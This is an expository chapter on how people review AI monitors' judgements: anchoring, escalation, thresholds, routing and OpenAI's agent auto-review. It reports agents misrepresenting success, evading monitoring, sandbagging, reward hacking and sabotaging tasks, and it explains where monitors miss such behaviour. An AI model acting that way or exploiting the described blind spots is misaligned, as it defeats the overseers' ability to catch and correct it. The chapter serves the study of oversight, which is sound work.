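If reviewers see the AI's verdict too early, an obvious remedy is to ask for their judgement first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the output, and could then revise it.

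The AI gave each finding a confidence score and showed a red flag if the score was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump in reporting at the cut-off suggests that radiologists were reacting to the flag itself rather than the score. The flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by 24 percentage points when the AI went first, and by 11 points when the radiologist went first. The order made little difference for findings that the lead radiologist had classed as critical, perhaps because participants examined those more carefully whatever the AI's output.

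For the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| | AI shown first | Radiologist judges first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the AI's verdict first therefore raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. If these figures are correct, that order is more accurate overall whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. However, the differences are small, and the researchers say the study was too small to detect them reliably.

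Judging first can also make people stubborn. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. This can help or hurt, depending on whether confident people are usually right.

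Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested judging first as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that push people to think before they accept advice. The other two made participants wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion or click a button to see it. The task was to look at a photograph of a meal and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants identified it, with the last row calculated from the other two.

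| | No AI | AI's suggestion with an explanation | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for those without an AI. Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of this loss. But participants also followed the AI less often when it was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and in every condition they did worse than the AI alone. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from anything that makes people stop and think, not specifically from judging first. Participants least liked the designs in which they best resisted the AI's mistakes, so such designs could be hard to keep in daily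 use.

In both studies, delaying the AI's output helps reviewers when the AI is wrong and hurts them when it is right. Whether to delay it therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong on the cases reviewers see. The monitor in an earlier example was right on nearly 99% of all transcripts, but only 6.5% of those it flagged were bad. Reviewers who see only flagged transcripts will mostly be looking at the monitor's mistakes, so a safeguard against deferring to it helps them much more than you would expect from its overall accuracy.

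Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. In the first, 150 participants each judged three cases, and the AI contradicted the testimony in the last one. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before making their own judgement. The design resembled a common arrangement in government, where an official clicks a button to confirm or change the system's assessment without ever giving a separate opinion.

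A more recent trial found no such advantage for judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 doctors to diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and discussed the differences. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%.

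One reason may be that the AI did not stay independent when it went second. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI even though it was instructed to disregard them. An organisation that wants two independent judgements therefore has to hide the reviewer's opinion from the monitor, as well as hiding the monitor's verdict from the reviewer.

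### Passing on facts without a verdict

Keeping the two judgements separate loses information, because a fixed rule combines only the verdicts, not the reasons behind them. Suppose a reviewer sees an agent open a file with an ordinary name and thinks nothing of it, but the monitor has searched 2,000 earlier steps and found one showing that the file contains the answers to the agent's test. Under independent review, the monitor can contribute only a flag or a score. If it shows the reviewer that step, the reviewer can open the file and be nearly certain. This is the best argument for sequential review. In the model of overlapping clues, it corresponds to a low λ, where the AI helps even a person who wrongly treats its evidence as independent.

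Agarwal and colleagues' experiment supports the distinction between facts and verdicts. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which contained facts that were not in the X-ray, but not when they saw the AI's predictions, which were mostly a second reading of an image they could already see. The experiment did not directly test an AI that passes on evidence without a verdict, because the history came from patients' records and no AI had selected it. In the meal experiment, participants saw the AI's reasons and still followed its wrong suggestions, so attaching an explanation to a verdict is not enough to keep reviewers from following it when it is wrong.

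A monitor could instead list the relevant steps, with links to the full transcript, and withhold its suspicion score. The list would still hint at the verdict, since a reviewer can guess why the monitor picked those steps. It could also discourage the reviewer from looking elsewhere, and so from finding what the monitor missed. To limit both problems, the organisation could ask the reviewer for one judgement before showing the list and another after, then reveal the score. It should keep every judgement, because the first is the only one the monitor has not influenced.

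Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict need not add much time. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time between judging first and seeing the verdict first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took roughly eleven minutes on average, and doctors who judged first took about a minute longer per case.

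## What happens when the AI decides which cases people see?

Under escalation, most cases never reach a reviewer, so how or when reviewers see the AI's verdict doesn't affect those cases. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) illustrates the volume that makes escalation necessary with an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, into the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse it all.

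### What reviewers can no longer correct

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and enough reviewers to read 2,000. Its monitor is the detector from the earlier examples, which catches 70% of bad cases with a 1% false alarm rate (d′ = 2.85). It flags 70 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad transcripts they read and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. They confirm 56 bad transcripts and 50 harmless ones.

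Human review raises the share of alarms that are genuine from 6.5% to 53%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 70% to 56%. The 30 bad transcripts that the monitor didn't flag are among the 98,931 that nobody reads, so better reviewers would not find them.

Escalation applies the "both" rule in two steps, because the monitor must flag a case and the reviewer must then agree. The organisation therefore benefits when the reviewer's false alarms differ from the monitor's. Different blind spots, which are very useful under the "either" rule, only lead the reviewer to dismiss bad cases that the monitor caught. Breast-screening programmes that let an AI choose which mammograms get a second reader face the same limit, since the second reader can't find cancers in mammograms the AI doesn't send them.

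After reading all the flagged transcripts, the organisation can still read 931 more. It could choose these at random from the unflagged transcripts, or lower the threshold until the monitor flags exactly 2,000.

| Use of 2,000 reads | Bad transcripts read | Bad transcripts confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of everything, no monitor | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,069 flagged, plus a random 931 unflagged | 70.3 | 56.2 |
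| The 2,000 with the highest suspicion scores | 78.3 | 62.6 |

The random sample does very little to catch bad transcripts. It adds 0.3 bad transcripts on average, compared with eight from lowering the threshold, and about three times in four it contains none.

The random sample is useful because it can reveal misbehaviour that the monitor misses, including kinds to which it gives its lowest scores. Lowering the threshold adds only transcripts that the monitor already scores as somewhat suspicious. However, a single sample of this size provides little information. If reviewers found nothing bad in 931 transcripts, the organisation could conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitor had missed no more than about 318. Fifty such samples would contain about 14 of the missed transcripts, enough for reviewers to start seeing what they have in common.

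The usefulness of sampling also depends on the base rate, which varies with what an organisation counts as bad. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in about as many. At a base rate of 2%, the same monitor would flag 1,400 bad transcripts and 980 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be correct. It would also miss 600 bad transcripts, and a random sample of 931 unflagged transcripts would contain about six of those.

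### Why the monitor's best threshold is not the pair's

Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and the person together. They were thinking of control rooms, cockpits and automated factories, where an alarm prompts an operator to examine the data. In their model, the operator and the alarm each receive a noisy signal, and the noise in the two is partly correlated. The system's performance depended heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacted with the alarm threshold.

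A simplified version with escalation shows one reason. In the example above, suppose the loss is 1,000 units for missing a bad transcript, 100 for stopping a harmless agent and 1 for reading a transcript. If the monitor acts alone, each false alarm stops a harmless agent, so the monitor needs a high threshold. If reviewers check the alarms first, most false alarms lead to only one read, so a much lower threshold is best.

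| Arrangement | Transcripts flagged | Bad ones caught | Harmless agents stopped | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor alone, at its own best threshold | 160 | 42 | 118 | 69,300 |
| With reviewers, at the same threshold | 160 | 34 | 6 | 66,800 |
| With reviewers, at the pair's best threshold | 1,724 | 61 | 82 | 48,900 |

Adding reviewers without changing the monitor's threshold barely helps, and the pipeline still catches fewer bad transcripts than the monitor alone. Most of the benefit comes from changing the threshold.

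But the lower threshold gives reviewers about eleven times as much to read, and the calculation assumes that they stay just as careful. If the extra work reduced the share of bad transcripts they recognise from 80% to below about 57%, the organisation would do better with the high threshold. Sorkin and Woods likewise concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when they set the alarm.

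### How reviewers respond when most alarms are false

Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance* and trusting that all is well without one *reliance*. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, which is known as the *cry-wolf effect*, while misses tend to reduce reliance. Both compliance and reliance matter when a person watches the raw data alongside the alarm. Under escalation, reliance is complete by design, because nobody looks at a transcript unless the monitor flags it.

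Wickens and Colcombe tested how the alarm threshold affected student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An imperfect alarm alerted them to these aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and roughly half were on a conflicting course. The first experiment, with twelve pilots, used a neutral threshold, and the second used a lower one.

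| | Conflicts that set off the alarm | Harmless aircraft that set off the alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral threshold | 36 of 46 | 10 of 34 | 22% |
| Lower threshold | 42 of 46 | 16 of 34 | 28% |

With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alarm, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but they did better at the joystick task. The researchers concluded that the lower threshold had also improved accuracy. They had expected something like this because a pilot who trusts the alarm to catch nearly everything can pay more attention to flying, and one who waits before responding sees more clearly where the other aircraft is heading. Adding a "maybe" level to the alarm gave no overall benefit.

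These results support accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, but only within limits. Even at the lower threshold, 72% of the alarms were genuine, compared with only 6.5% in the example with 100,000 transcripts. Wickens and Colcombe warn that operators who face many false alarms may ignore the system's advice. They also read Sorkin and Woods's analysis as showing that a person with an alarm can beat the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

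Just as people may stop responding to alarms, users may turn off requests for approval when they get too many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes two older modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the default mode, Codex asks the user before any action outside its sandbox, although many of these actions are mundane. In "Full Access" mode, it never asks. The paper reports that frequent requests frustrate users and lead some to switch to Full Access, which removes the check on dangerous actions as well as harmless ones.

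Reviewers can also miss a larger share of bad cases because bad cases are rare, which psychologists who study visual search call the *prevalence effect*. This happens partly because the best threshold rises as bad cases become rarer. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best threshold gives a detection rate of 84% when half of the transcripts are bad, 37% when 6.5% are bad (as in the flagged pile above), and less than 1% when 0.1% are bad.

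Escalation therefore helps reviewers by giving them a pile in which bad transcripts are 65 times as common as in the whole set. The organisation can do more by telling them how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A reviewer of the flagged pile who believes a miss is 14 times as bad should return to the threshold that catches 84%. This calculation leaves out fatigue and boredom, which instructions may not be enough to offset.

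The opposite danger is *complacency*, trusting a system too much to check it properly. In the research that Wickens and Colcombe review, people kept relying on aids that were right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would have done better without them. Aids that were more reliable than the person improved results, but not as much as if the person had always followed the aid.

In OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, AI models searched agents' logs for misbehavior. They detected 71–81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though all of those cases were synthetic. They also caught about 98% of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it as intended), but raised 1.5 false alarms for every real catch. Reviewers could tolerate that rate, but if the same models searched logs in which reward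 hacking was a tenth as common, they would raise at least 15 false alarms per catch.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

An organisation can instead send people the cases the AI is unsure about. Unlike plain escalation, this includes doubtful cases that the AI would have cleared. The AI must be less confident when it is wrong for people to receive a larger share of the opportunity (cases where only the person is right) than of the risk (cases where only the AI is right). Researchers call this property *metacognitive sensitivity*. The percentages below show how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, the measure used in Li and Steyvers's comparison of two monitors, so 50% is chance.

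Calibration does not guarantee sensitivity. An AI that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives a router no way to pick out its errors. Engineers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores. Rescaling leaves the scores in the same order, however, so it does not help a router that needs to know which answers are weakest. As *Beyond Accuracy* explains, improving sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. (This is a paper by Li and Steyvers, separate from the 2026 study of AI auditors that shares its main title.)

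Li and Steyvers's formula for comparing monitors also gives the share of cases that a router should hand over. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the reviewer's accuracy on every case, and d the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in log odds and divided by the spread. The best router hands over a case whenever the AI is less likely to be right than the reviewer. Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal curve that lies below x. Then

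share of cases handed over = a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)

r = (log odds of h − log odds of a) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

The first term in the share covers correct answers that the AI hands over needlessly, and the second covers its errors. The table applies the formula to an AI that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time.

| Metacognitive sensitivity | Cases handed over | AI errors that reach the reviewer | Final accuracy |
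| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 64% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 90.0% |
| 92% | 10.5% | 62% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 10.7% | 89% | 95.7% |

At 92% sensitivity, the reviewer corrects errors in 4.4% of all cases and introduces them in 1.3%. But 38% of the AI's errors are made with high enough confidence that they are never reviewed. The reviewer's 70% accuracy is also optimistic if cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. The AI is right on about 41% of the cases it hands over, so a reviewer who was no more accurate on those cases would not reduce the total number of errors.

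Li and Steyvers tested the effect on 110 people, who watched moving dots in four colours for three seconds and picked the colour with the most dots. Participants rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Each person worked with one of five AI assistants for 100 rounds.

| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
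| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

With an assistant whose confidence carried no information, people were about as accurate as the assistant. With the most sensitive assistant of the same accuracy, people beat it by 12 points. People reached 78% accuracy with an assistant that was right only 55% of the time, which was better than they did with more accurate assistants whose confidence was less informative. If human and AI errors were independent, the oracle ceilings for the last two rows would be about 84% and 81%, so people came fairly close to the ceiling in both cases.

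However, the participants saw the correct answer after every round, which gave them a good chance to learn what the AI's confidence meant. Someone reviewing agent transcripts may never find out whether a dismissed case was harmless. The participants also made the final choice in every round. The experiment therefore shows that informative confidence helps people choose between answers, but it did not test a router that keeps cases from people when the AI is confident.

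Confidence is harder to use when bad cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor can label every transcript harmless with 99.9% confidence and still be calibrated, so a router optimised only for accuracy would send reviewers almost nothing. An organisation that cares much more about misses than about false alarms should send reviewers any transcript whose chance of being bad, multiplied by the harm a reviewer could prevent, outweighs the effort of reading it. Routing by confidence then amounts to escalating every transcript whose chance of being bad exceeds a low threshold.

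### Learning when to defer

A cut-off on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how good people are at each kind of case. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed an alternative called *learning to defer*, which trains the AI to minimise the total number of errors, counting its own on the cases it keeps and the person's on those it hands over. The best rule is to defer a case when the person is more likely than the AI to be right about it.

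This can reverse what a confidence cut-off would do. Suppose the monitor is right on 60% of transcripts in an unfamiliar programming language and the reviewer is right on 50%. The monitor should keep those cases, however low its confidence is. If it is right on 85% of transcripts about file permissions, but a reviewer who can ask the agent's user is right on 95%, it should pass those cases to the reviewer even though its confidence is fairly high. Training can also let the AI specialise, since it no longer has to do well on cases it will pass to the reviewer.

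The method needs examples that people have judged and whose true labels are known. An organisation that has only escalated flagged transcripts has no record of how well its reviewers do on unflagged ones, so a router trained on its files would have no basis for estimating their accuracy on those cases. Reviewing random samples of unflagged transcripts would slowly fill this gap. Deferral may also change how reviewers judge. If they saw a mix of cases during training and later receive mostly difficult or mostly harmless ones, their accuracy and thresholds may shift, which would make the router's estimates out of date.

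### Checking unflagged cases in order of risk

An organisation can use a second signal to choose among unflagged cases instead of sampling them at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. They can avoid this by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but staff cannot check every case.

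The simulation compared three strategies on federal quality control data for 2024:

- In *risk-based review*, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff check chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes, and staff have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in it.
- In *AI-based review*, a language model compares the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags are genuine. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a genuine error 80% of the time.
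- In *combined review*, staff check all the AI's flags and then give ordinary reviews to the cases without flags, starting with the riskiest.

All these rates are assumptions, since nobody has yet shown how well AI finds SNAP errors. The second strategy is limited because an AI that reads the file can notice a mistyped wage, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% got below it, depending on the kinds of error the AI could detect.

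| Strategy | AI detects fewer kinds of error | Main assumptions | AI detects more kinds of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-based | 14 | 19 | 27 |
| Risk-based | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Combined | 25 | 26 | 27 |

Massachusetts illustrates the escalation limit. AI-based review ran out of errors it could detect while the state's error rate was still above 6%, so more staff time could not help. Combined review got the rate below 6% because people also searched the unflagged files. Where risk-based and combined review both succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

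Some of this advantage comes from assuming that flags are quicker to check and more likely to lead to a correction. When Chohlas-Wood varied these and other assumptions, combined review remained cheaper than risk-based review in most jurisdictions. But the simulation also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not it leaves a trace in the file. If a person reading the file can't detect undisclosed income any better than the AI can, ordinary review would catch fewer of the errors the AI misses than the table shows.

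Reviewers can also miss errors if they check only what the AI flagged. In the simulation, staff do not search flagged cases for other errors, which is one reason combined review fell just short in Washington, D.C., where it removed 55% of the error by value but needed to remove 57%. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms or dismisses one flagged step in an agent's transcript without reading the rest could miss a second problem.

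The simulation's cost figures would not apply to agent monitoring, where far fewer than 80% of flags may be genuine. It could still be useful for an organisation to follow the same order of work, dealing with the monitor's flags first and then spending its remaining time on unflagged sessions in which an agent had access to valuable systems, whatever score the monitor gave them.

### How AI developers arrange it

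AI developers have shifted much of the initial review from people to models. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026), monitors built from developers' own internal models are now the main oversight of the agents working inside those companies. If these monitors share blind spots with the agents, human reviewers can correct the resulting errors only in the cases they see.

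OpenAI's auto-review system gives an idea of how few do. When Codex wants to act outside its sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
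| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have faced 720 requests instead of three. If the reviewing agent's denials were all correct and it missed nothing, only about 1% of those requests should have been refused, and it is hard for a person to stay attentive when refusals are so rarely needed. The AI reviewer could therefore plausibly be safer than a tired user, and OpenAI says the AI reviewer catches many of the actions people would want stopped. But a dangerous action among the 713 approvals would go ahead without anyone seeing it, and the snapshot does not show whether there were any. The ratios also vary with the task and the sandbox's settings.

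OpenAI tested the monitor that can pause its long-running agents by replaying a small set of tasks on which the agent had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and because they were based on known incidents, they cannot show how the monitor handles kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. OpenAI describes its first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since been tuning the system to interrupt users less. If it does this by raising the threshold, the monitor will miss more misbehaviour unless its sensitivity also improves.

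OpenAI lists three kinds of checks for the layered system that monitors its internal traffic: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Audits could reveal misses that no prepared test covers, as long as auditors read some sessions that no automated layer flagged.

In its July 2026 account of the long-running agents, OpenAI says it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the company would learn of many failures through the same monitor, so the lack of observed incidents could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed something. Regular human review of randomly chosen sessions would help distinguish between these explanations.

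## How often do human-AI combinations beat the better of the two?

On average, pairing people with AI gives worse results than using the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed.

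The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This let them compare experiments that measured performance differently. A g of −0.23 means the combinations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the better of the human or the AI alone.

| Combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
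| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better single source, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better single source, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better single source, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better single source, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better single source, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

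Deciding whether a transcript is bad is a choice among fixed options, so the loss of 0.27 is the relevant figure for monitoring. The gain for creating content, such as text or images, is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

The combinations beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and fell short of it when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. But part of the pattern follows from the definition of complementarity, which requires the combination to beat both people alone and the AI alone. If people are already better than the AI, any improvement from its help is enough, but if the AI is better, its help has to raise their performance above its own.

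In one of the experiments, participants looked for fake hotel reviews or identified birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. The AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds. It helped more with the reviews, but only the bird result counts as complementarity, because people with AI help still did worse on the reviews than the AI alone. In the pooled results, AI help also improved people's performance more where the AI was stronger (by 0.74) than where people were (by 0.46).

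These experiments provide little evidence about independent review, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is probably partly because the researchers searched for words such as "assist", "aid" and "collaborate", required a human and an AI to work together on a task, and excluded simulations. A study that records human and AI answers separately and then calculates the result of combining them by a fixed rule could easily fall outside those criteria. The average loss therefore mostly reflects how people use advice, including problems such as double counting and anchoring. Only three experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

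The average also poorly predicts how any particular pipeline will perform. Nearly 98% of the variation among the results came from something other than sampling error, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

CriticGPT (2024), a language model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, is an early example from AI oversight. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also mention that CriticGPT invented more bugs when its criticism was more thorough. If people could remove the invented bugs without discarding real ones, the pair would be a better detector than the model alone, even if it found no more real bugs.

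### Routing between separate judgements

Three linked studies tested both routing and assistance on tasks that resemble AI oversight. Rishub Jain was a leading researcher on all three. In the earliest, the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though people were clearly less accurate than the AI. A single person was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time.

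The gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 more sentences judged correctly. Getting them with this rule would take around 1,500 human judgements, or about 50 for each extra correct answer. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may overstate it somewhat. But a range of cut-offs gave some improvement, so the existence of a gain does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

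Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend this success to other kinds of question. They used 1,586 items from eight datasets covering web searches, long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times and reported its confidence. About 420 people answered the same items, with at least three people per item.

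The researchers set their routing cut-offs on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, the majority of people were right on 49.9%, and the best routing rules were right on 69.3%. The rules' gain of 0.4 points over the AI is about four items. The researchers estimate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

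People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would reach about 78% accuracy (the oracle ceiling). The actual rules achieved very little of that possible gain because they left at least 93% of items to the AI.

The problem was worst on the deception tasks. On 306 transcripts from these tasks, the AI's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, whichever way the researchers calculated confidence. This means its metacognitive sensitivity was about 50%, which recalibration cannot improve.

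Yet people had something to add on these tasks, because they and the AI noticed different problems. In one dataset, an AI tutor secretly tries to get the user to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find a researcher's email address. People noticed when the tutor was steering the conversation towards the email address, and the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. In another dataset, people recognised misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage that could be found only by checking each action against the instructions, such as a payment of the wrong amount.

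Shi and colleagues then focused on tasks relevant to AI safety. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. A majority vote of three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. Adding this to Sonnet's 65.3% gives the researchers' ceiling of 78.0% for combining the two.

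People also made a better second source than another model would have. Sonnet's errors correlated more strongly with Gemini 3 Flash's errors (0.60) than people's errors did with models' errors (0.41). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though they were less accurate overall.

Routing achieved little of this potential. The table shows one of the routing rules, which uses both sources' confidence to estimate how likely each is to be right, then follows the one with the higher estimate. The researchers fitted the rule on some items and tested it on 3,163 others.

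| Task | Sonnet | People | Routing | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 53.4% | 46.1% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 49.2% | 39.9% | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| Knowledge of other cultures | 72.8% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Facts that require a web search | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
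| When groups should be treated differently | 84.5% | 37.9% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 78.3% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Whether an agent is sabotaging its task | 68.9% | 61.0% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| All items | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

Routing beat both sources on four of the eight tasks, but its advantage over Sonnet was statistically clear on only two of these, the cultural questions and the web searches. Across all items, routing gained about one point, while a perfect router would have gained 12.

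Shi and colleagues also report a less favourable figure. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source, even though they credited each combination with whichever routing rule did best on the test items. This standard is stricter than the one in the last row of the table, because the better source can differ between datasets. On the robot tasks, for example, routing scored one point higher than Sonnet but more than five points lower than the people alone.

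Confident errors explain much of that shortfall. Sonnet answered each item five times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often those answers agreed. Sonnet approved many unsafe robot tasks all five times. A rule that followed the more confident source, and kept Sonnet's answer in a tie, therefore kept Sonnet's wrong answer in 39 cases where all the people had agreed on the right one. Gemini's confidence was even less useful. The routing rule in the table learned to follow Gemini on every item, so it missed all 418 cases in which people could have corrected Gemini.

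An organisation might instead route by subject, sending suspected manipulation to people and technical checks to the AI. Shi and colleagues tested this by turning the patterns Xu and colleagues had found into written instructions for a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose who should answer. On average, the results were about one point worse than if the AI had answered everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions improved results on deceptive messages but significantly worsened them on cultural questions. Even a convincing explanation of who did better on past tasks can therefore fail when used to assign new ones.

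### What happened when people saw the AI's work

The fact-checking study also tested whether an AI could help people with the 280 sentences it was least sure about. Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups, each of which saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it. People who saw none of it were right 67.3% of the time. Showing people a list of search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. No other form of assistance clearly improved accuracy.

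Showing people only the quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was correct. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached 84–86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate this overreliance. Showing one argument for each side avoided it, but did not improve accuracy when the AI was right.

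These results support the earlier suggestion that a monitor should pass on facts without its verdict. Here, unlike in the radiology experiment, an AI selected the facts. The quotations may have helped even when the verdict was wrong, because an AI can draw a wrong conclusion from good sources.

The researchers then collected more judgements from people who saw the quotations. Their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing with their answers reached 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% when routing used unassisted people's answers.

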